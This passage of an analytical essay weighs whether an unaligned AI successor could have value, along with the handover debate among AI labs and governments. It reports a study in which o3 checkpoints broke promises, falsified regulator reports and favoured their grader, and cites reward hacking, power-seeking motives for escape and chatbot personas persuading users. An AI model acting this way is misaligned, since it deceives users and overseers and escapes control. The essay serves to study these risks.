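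The astronomer Martin Rees, who has told Faggella that humans should step aside for conscious machines, explained why in *On the Future* (2018). He sees no reason not to welcome the machines' dominance if they are conscious, but finds the posthuman future bleak if they are zombies, which behave intelligently but experience nothing. On this view, *r* depends almost entirely on whether the machines are conscious. This leaves out what they would want, which Christiano rightly considers more important.

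If nothing has value unless someone is conscious, the two concerns combine as *r* = *cv*, where *c* is the probability that the AI's civilization contains conscious beings (not necessarily the AIs in charge) and *v* is its average value if it does. If *c* and *v* are both 0.5, *r* is 25%, the same as Christiano's figure, and proof that the AIs were conscious would raise it only to 50%. Rees's conclusion also requires *v* to be close to 1.

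Some philosophers reject the formula's assumption, holding that a being with desires and goals can matter morally even if it feels nothing. On this view, an unconscious civilization that got what it wanted could have value. But the view makes it hard to explain what would be wrong with a universe that an AI had filled with paperclips, if that was what the AI wanted. Yudkowsky instead thinks a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist, though he is somewhat hesitant because he finds consciousness confusing. Someone unsure between these views should give the unconscious civilization some value, though probably not much.

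Research on digital minds, meaning computer systems capable of experience, bears mainly on *c*. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2022), Bostrom and Carl Shulman start from the idea that consciousness doesn't depend on what a mind is made of. In a 2025 survey by Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad, 67 researchers and other professionals gave a median probability of 90% that digital minds are possible in principle, and 20% that the first would exist by 2030. Many of the respondents work on the subject, so they may take it more seriously than most experts do. Even if digital minds are possible, *c* could be low because an AI may have no reason to build them.

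Shulman and Bostrom have also suggested that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans out of the same resources. This possibility raises *r* only if an unaligned AI would create such minds and people would refuse to, because an aligned AI could create them too.

### Futures worse than an empty one

An AI that is indifferent to suffering could make *r* negative. Humans evolved empathy partly because they had to live with one another, but an AI that ruled alone wouldn't need to get along with anyone. How much suffering it caused might depend on how simple a suffering mind can be. If very simple programs can suffer, an AI could run vast numbers of them in its ordinary work without intending harm. Partial success at alignment wouldn't necessarily prevent this, since an AI that cared only about humans might ignore the suffering of other minds. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent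 is also poor protection for a digital mind if its designer can make it willing to accept anything.

A commenter on Soares's essay argued that if an AI might pick up a trace of human kindness, as Christiano suggested, it might equally pick up a trace of human cruelty, such as pleasure in an enemy's pain. The commenter might rather have a misaligned AI kill everyone than find out what else it would do to them. Christiano replied that he doubted misaligned AI was responsible for most of the risk of vast suffering, and wasn't even sure it increased that risk. Factory farming gives his doubt some support, since humans already inflict suffering on an enormous scale for slightly cheaper food.

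Even a small chance of a terrible future can dominate the average. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that an unaligned AI has a 50% chance of producing a future worth 0.6, a 45% chance of an empty one worth 0, and a 5% chance of a terrible one worth −1. Then *r* is 0.30 − 0.05 = 0.25. If the terrible future is worth −10, *r* falls to −0.20. Two people could agree on every probability and still disagree about whether an unaligned AI is better than extinction, because one gives suffering more weight.

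### What one training run instilled

Most of these estimates depend on what AIs would come to want, and researchers have begun to measure how training affects that. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks, and training reinforces whatever scored well. The hope is that the model learns to do what its users and developers want. It might instead learn to do whatever it thinks the grader wants, and the two look identical as long as the grader rewards the right things. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what models believed about their graders:

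1. They generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos and news articles, about a world in which the grader and some other authority want opposite things. In one, the grader prefers single quotation marks in computer code and OpenAI's leadership prefers double ones.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks. If the copies behave differently, the direction of the difference shows which authority has more influence.

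The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, planted the beliefs through training because a model that read them in a prompt might suspect a test. They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a run without safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. When the documents described a conflict between two of those other authorities, the results changed comparatively little over the run, so the trend isn't just a growing willingness to obey whoever the documents describe.

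The team also tested honesty, since quotation marks are harmless. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Told that the grader wants the task finished and leadership wants honesty | Told the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

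The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version had broken its promise close to 87% of the time before it saw any of the documents, which suggests it already put finishing the task first. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

This counts against Barnett's hope that human text will give AIs roughly human values. The o3 model learned from a lot of human text, and further training still made it more responsive to its grader. An AI that wanted approval for its own sake might, if it escaped, take over the grading process and use the universe to keep its score high. That would resemble Christiano's automated PepsiCo, and *r* would be close to zero. The results also suggest that tests of candidate successors could mislead, since the late version usually kept its promise when it believed that honesty would score well.

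The experiment can't show what o3 would do if it controlled the universe. Højmark and colleagues measured whose preferences the model followed, but a model might please its grader only to protect some other aim, which could be good or bad. They studied a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and on two of their four main tests the rise was smaller and less certain. The versions they tested also lacked the safety training that companies give models before release.

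What the grader rewards seems to matter too. The team tested a version of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that Redwood Research had trained in a setup where it could score well by tampering with the tests of its code. In a comparison of coding styles, this version shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Developers who stop rewarding that kind of cheating may therefore be able to raise *r* somewhat, even if they never set out to build a successor.

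## Judging whether the fallback weakens human control

People could act on the fallback in three ways. Researchers could study which AIs would be good successors. Developers could give an AI good values of its own while still training it to accept human control. Or people could build an AI they judge to be a good successor and put it in charge on purpose.

Studying which AIs would be good successors carries the least risk. Christiano called for more of this work in 2018, when he thought hardly anyone had done it, and he guessed that the question was the most important in moral philosophy. He also called it time-sensitive, presumably because people with an aligned AI could leave most other moral questions until later. The work would take a few people away from alignment, but even a discouraging answer would help. Evidence that people can't build anything close to a good successor would strengthen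 the case for keeping control.

Giving a controllable AI good values is harder to do safely. Joe Carlsmith, in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*, explains that an AI might want power because, if it cares how the world turns out in the long run, it will often get more of what it wants by controlling everything than by continuing to do what people want. This applies even if the AI's aims are good. An AI that wanted to fill the galaxies with happy people would have a reason to resist overseers who might not do so. The values that would raise *r* the most can therefore make an escape more likely.

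Developers could avoid some of this conflict by focusing on how the AI behaves. Honesty, kindness and an unwillingness to take power make an AI easier to control, and they would also protect people if oversight broke down. But they have less bearing on what the AI would do with the stars, which is most of what *r* measures. Some improvements involve no conflict. For example, a model is also easier to supervise when developers stop rewarding it for cheating on coding tests.

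Deliberately putting a successor in charge makes the loss of control certain. The case for doing so depends entirely on how good the successor is and how bad the alternative looks.

### How much extra risk is the insurance worth?

Here *p* is the chance of losing control, whereas in the earlier examples it was the chance that alignment succeeds. If aligned AI is again worth 1 and an escaped AI is worth *r*, the expected value is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × *r*, or 1 − *p*(1 − *r*).

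If *p* is 20% and *r* is 25%, the future is worth 0.85. Work on successors that raises *r* to 35% increases that value to 0.87. But if the work also makes people less careful and *p* rises to about 23%, the gain disappears. In general, the gain disappears once *p* has grown by a factor of (1 − old *r*)/(1 − new *r*). The table applies this formula to several made-up cases, each starting from a *p* of 20%.

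| Change in *r* | Value before | Value after, if *p* stays at 20% | *p* at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50% to 0% | 0.70 | 0.80 | 30% |
| Stays at 0% | 0.80 | 0.80 | Any rise is a loss |
| 25% to 35% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 23% |
| 80% to 90% | 0.96 | 0.98 | 40% |

These numbers are only illustrative, but they help explain why people disagree so sharply. Someone who expects AIs to use the universe well can accept a doubling of *p* in return for a modest improvement, while someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that *r* is near zero, and thinks nobody can raise it, should regard the whole project as a dangerous distraction.

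Work on successors also competes with work on control for researchers' time. In the third case, cutting *p* from 20% to about 17.3% would gain as much as raising *r* by ten percentage points. If the same researchers could reduce *p* by that much instead, they should.

The calculation ignores harm to people now alive, and including it changes the result greatly. Suppose the harm to people on Earth makes a loss of control worse by 1, as much as the whole future is worth. Raising *r* from 80% to 90% then justifies letting *p* rise only to about 22%, not 40%. So even someone optimistic about the distant galaxies should accept very little extra risk if a takeover would probably kill people. The calculation also ignores consent. Someone who thinks that nobody may gamble with other people's lives without their consent will reject the trade whatever the numbers are.

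The same formula gives the standard that a successor built on purpose has to beat. With *r* at 25%, that standard drops from 0.85 to about 0.63 if *p* rises from 20% to 50%, which is close to Christiano's recent estimate for development at full speed. Anyone who wants to build a successor therefore has a motive to exaggerate the chance of losing control.

### Why people might become careless

Christiano was "a bit scared" of the subject because he thought it let people hope for the best without real justification. People usually learn eventually that their wishful thinking was wrong, but they only get to build this kind of AI once, so they might find out too late. A company that believed *r* was 80% would have an easy excuse to skip an expensive safety test. But many people are hopeful without having studied the question, and studying it may well lower their estimates. Christiano's own comparison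 with an automated PepsiCo is not reassuring. Slogans about worthy successors seem more dangerous than research on them, although researchers can't control whether a company's managers remember the research or the slogans.

He also expected developers to be able to make AIs especially good at attracting sympathy. He imagined an AI with PepsiCo's aims that was much better than humans at seeming human, in a world where anyone who doubted it looked like a moral monster. People in that world might refuse to shut down a dangerous system. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in 2025 that some personas of the chatbot ChatGPT-4o had already persuaded users to give them resources and advocate for AI rights, and he expected later systems to be better at this.

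Christiano also recognized the opposite danger, that people can be terrible to creatures that deserve sympathy. He proposed thinking hard about what the AIs are actually like, and treating them with compassion while we are unsure. This needn't weaken human control much. An operator who suspects that a model can suffer can stop giving it distressing work and still keep the power to switch it off.

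Kulveit has a broader theory of why successionist ideas spread. Most people building advanced AI have heard the arguments that it could be catastrophic but keep building it, which is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to see themselves as a hero. The prospect of becoming obsolete is also sad. Kulveit argues that ideas which relieve this discomfort tend to spread, whether or not they are true, and that successionism relieves it very well. It lets builders see themselves as heroes and humanity's end as progress, and if the outcome is inevitable, nobody has to feel guilty for failing to stop it.

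A commenter answered that explaining a belief doesn't refute it. People might worry about extinction from AI because they enjoy possessing a momentous secret, for example, but that wouldn't show that the worry is mistaken. Kulveit replied that successionism doesn't help anyone predict events or solve practical problems, and that almost no philosophers endorse the forms he described, so its spread needs some other explanation. The commenter is right about the logic, but a comforting idea that makes builders less careful raises *p* even if the idea is true. A bigger weakness is that Kulveit describes a plausible mechanism without measuring it. Another commenter thought that most successionists had never felt the sadness that the idea is supposed to relieve.

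Reports from the industry best fit the part of his theory about inevitability. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard in October 2026 about a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will replace humans as the driving force behind society. In The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball explains that people expect this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), the writer Ruxandra Teslo describes an employee of a large AI lab who said that permanent rule by an AI wasn't his preferred outcome, but that he couldn't see any other option.

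Fatalism like this can raise *p* even without successionism, because people who think they can't keep control have little reason to try. A fallback goal might worsen that fatalism by making defeat look tolerable. It might also help some people face the risk honestly, since a danger is easier to think about when there is something to do about it. Nobody seems to have tested which effect is larger.

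### Human control as the only acceptable aim

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, objects to succession even if the successor would be better than humans. She prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family, and she wouldn't sterilize or kill her relatives to replace them with smarter, kinder and happier people. She would accept very gradual change that each generation endorsed, like the evolution of apes into humans. She compares succession instead to a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

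An inborn preference isn't automatically a good one. One commenter, for example, mentioned an inborn desire to hurt opponents that they work hard to suppress. But most people who think carefully about loving their families don't conclude that they should stop.

Another critic of succession argued more generally that people may protect themselves and their descendants without first proving that humans are the best possible use of the universe. A reader pointed out that if everyone may pursue their own goals without justifying them, so may the people who want to build a successor, and so may the AI. Loyalty therefore needs support from a principle of consent. Kulveit offers one, arguing that most people want their children to inherit the future, so succession would mostly require force or trickery. On this view, AI builders may want a successor, but they have no right to impose one on everyone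 else.

Lack of consent is a powerful objection to building a successor on purpose, but a much weaker objection to a fallback, because people who train an AI to behave well in case it escapes aren't choosing to let it escape.

Panickssery also accepts that it is worth trying to build a worthy successor if human extinction is near-inevitable. She thinks the risk from AI is low in absolute terms, so by her estimate this condition isn't met now. Her condition is stricter than Christiano's test, but someone still has to judge whether it is met. The people with the most information will probably be those building the AI, and if Kulveit is right, they also have the greatest need for a comforting answer.

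### Between control and trust

In his essay series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), Carlsmith looks for a position between controlling AIs completely and trusting them. He has since joined Anthropic, but says in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety* (2025) that he speaks only for himself.

Carlsmith takes seriously the possibility that an AI with alien values would kill everyone, and he doesn't suggest giving it power in the hope that it will be kind. But he is wary of concluding that people must control everything. If a small difference in values is enough to ruin the future, each person has a reason to seize control from other people as well as from AIs. Humans have developed better ways of living with those who want different things, including property rights, bargaining and tolerance. Carlsmith considers these part of what is worth defending in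 human values, and thinks people should apply some of them to AIs.

This approach could also reduce *p*, because an AI that can get some of what it wants peacefully has less reason to rebel. Suppose it expects people to let it achieve 10% of its aims. If a successful takeover would achieve all of them and a failed one would achieve none, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 10%. If people offered it nothing, any chance of success would make an attempt worthwhile.

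The bargain works only if the AI believes that people will keep their side, and an AI that is sure of winning has no need to bargain. Carlsmith calls an AI having the opportunity to take control a very specific scenario, and contrasts it with one where power is more widely distributed and alignment is going decently. His approach suits the second scenario much better. Even there, people can respect an AI's interests without giving it the final say, which is a smaller commitment than looking for a worthy successor.

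### The dispute over handover

In late 2026 an argument over handing control to aligned AI spread from blogs to the leaders of AI companies. The blogger Scott Alexander described several versions of such a handover. Teslo thinks Alexander favors the one he called "God", in which people satisfy themselves that a godlike AI is fully aligned and then ask it to "arrange the world as you see fit".

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), written under a pen name during a visit to Forethought, makes a longer case for handing control to AIs that change their values after careful moral thought. It argues that AIs could be more virtuous and intelligent than people, and could make decisions quickly enough to deal with very rapid technological change. Before any handover, the author would want strong evidence that the AIs weren't scheming, along with stable preferences,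 real skill at philosophy, and a good record on smaller decisions, such as running a company.

Bentham's Bulldog has several answers to the charge that handing control to AIs would disenfranchise people. One is that citizens already give power to elected representatives, but voters can remove a representative, and they probably couldn't remove a superintelligence. Another is that people could keep the solar system and let AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe, but keeping it would depend on the AIs' continuing goodwill. A third is that most future beings will probably be digital, so keeping power from them would disenfranchise far more minds than handover would. This is harder to answer, though it supports giving digital minds some rights more clearly than it supports giving them control.

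The essay also shows how support for good AI rule can conflict with efforts to keep control. Bentham's Bulldog is "somewhat worried" about short-term actions to prevent handover, because they make an eventual handover less likely. They would wait to hand over control until people have solved alignment, unless "the alternative is worse". That exception lets people choose the fallback, and it again depends on someone judging that the alternatives are bad enough.

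Teslo's main objection is about consent. Even in the optimistic versions, people would live comfortably in a civilization whose direction they no longer decided, and Teslo finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there or when most of humanity would have agreed to this arrangement. Teslo also does not see how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent. Sigal Samuel's argument that value is always value to someone supports the same side, because it would leave an AI no cosmic standard to justify overruling the people it governed.

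Williams (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that Teslo estimates 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside the AI companies. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks when the essay appeared, so the figure is better treated as an impression than a survey result.

Some of the companies' leaders have publicly opposed handover. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported on November 25 that executives at rival AI companies were objecting to a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, suspects that these executives are largely from OpenAI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted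 people to surrender their free will. He wrote in a post, quoted in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026), that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes".

Williams doesn't believe the denial, and points to Amodei's essays and to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Mowshowitz finds the denial consistent with everything Amodei has said in public, and the closest he found to contrary evidence was a slide from a 2023 company presentation. *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (Despain Zhou, 2026) quotes an Anthropic slide from that year that describes a "utopia ruled by God in a box". A three-year-old slide is weak evidence of Anthropic's current plans.

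How much work the companies delegate to AI may matter more than what their leaders believe. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has said its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of the next model. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who remarked that opposing handover in principle is easy, but that organizations end up giving more and more of themselves to AI whatever their original goals. People could lose control this way without anyone choosing a successor or checking whether it was a good one.

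Mowshowitz also complains that the opponents of handover have no workable plan. The only less bad alternative he knows of is not building superintelligence. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, hopes that aligned AIs can stay ahead of misaligned ones and help people monitor them. But this would require limiting the speed of progress, and Mowshowitz notes that Barak doesn't know a good way to do that. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They also call it imperative to keep building smarter AI, so much depends on where they would set the limit.

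On November 30, 2026, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in a statement the UK Prime Minister's Office published as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement that includes human oversight and independent checks. A strict rule of this kind would forbid both handover and building a successor on purpose. It would still permit insurance, because a government can require developers to keep an AI under control and to prepare in case they fail.
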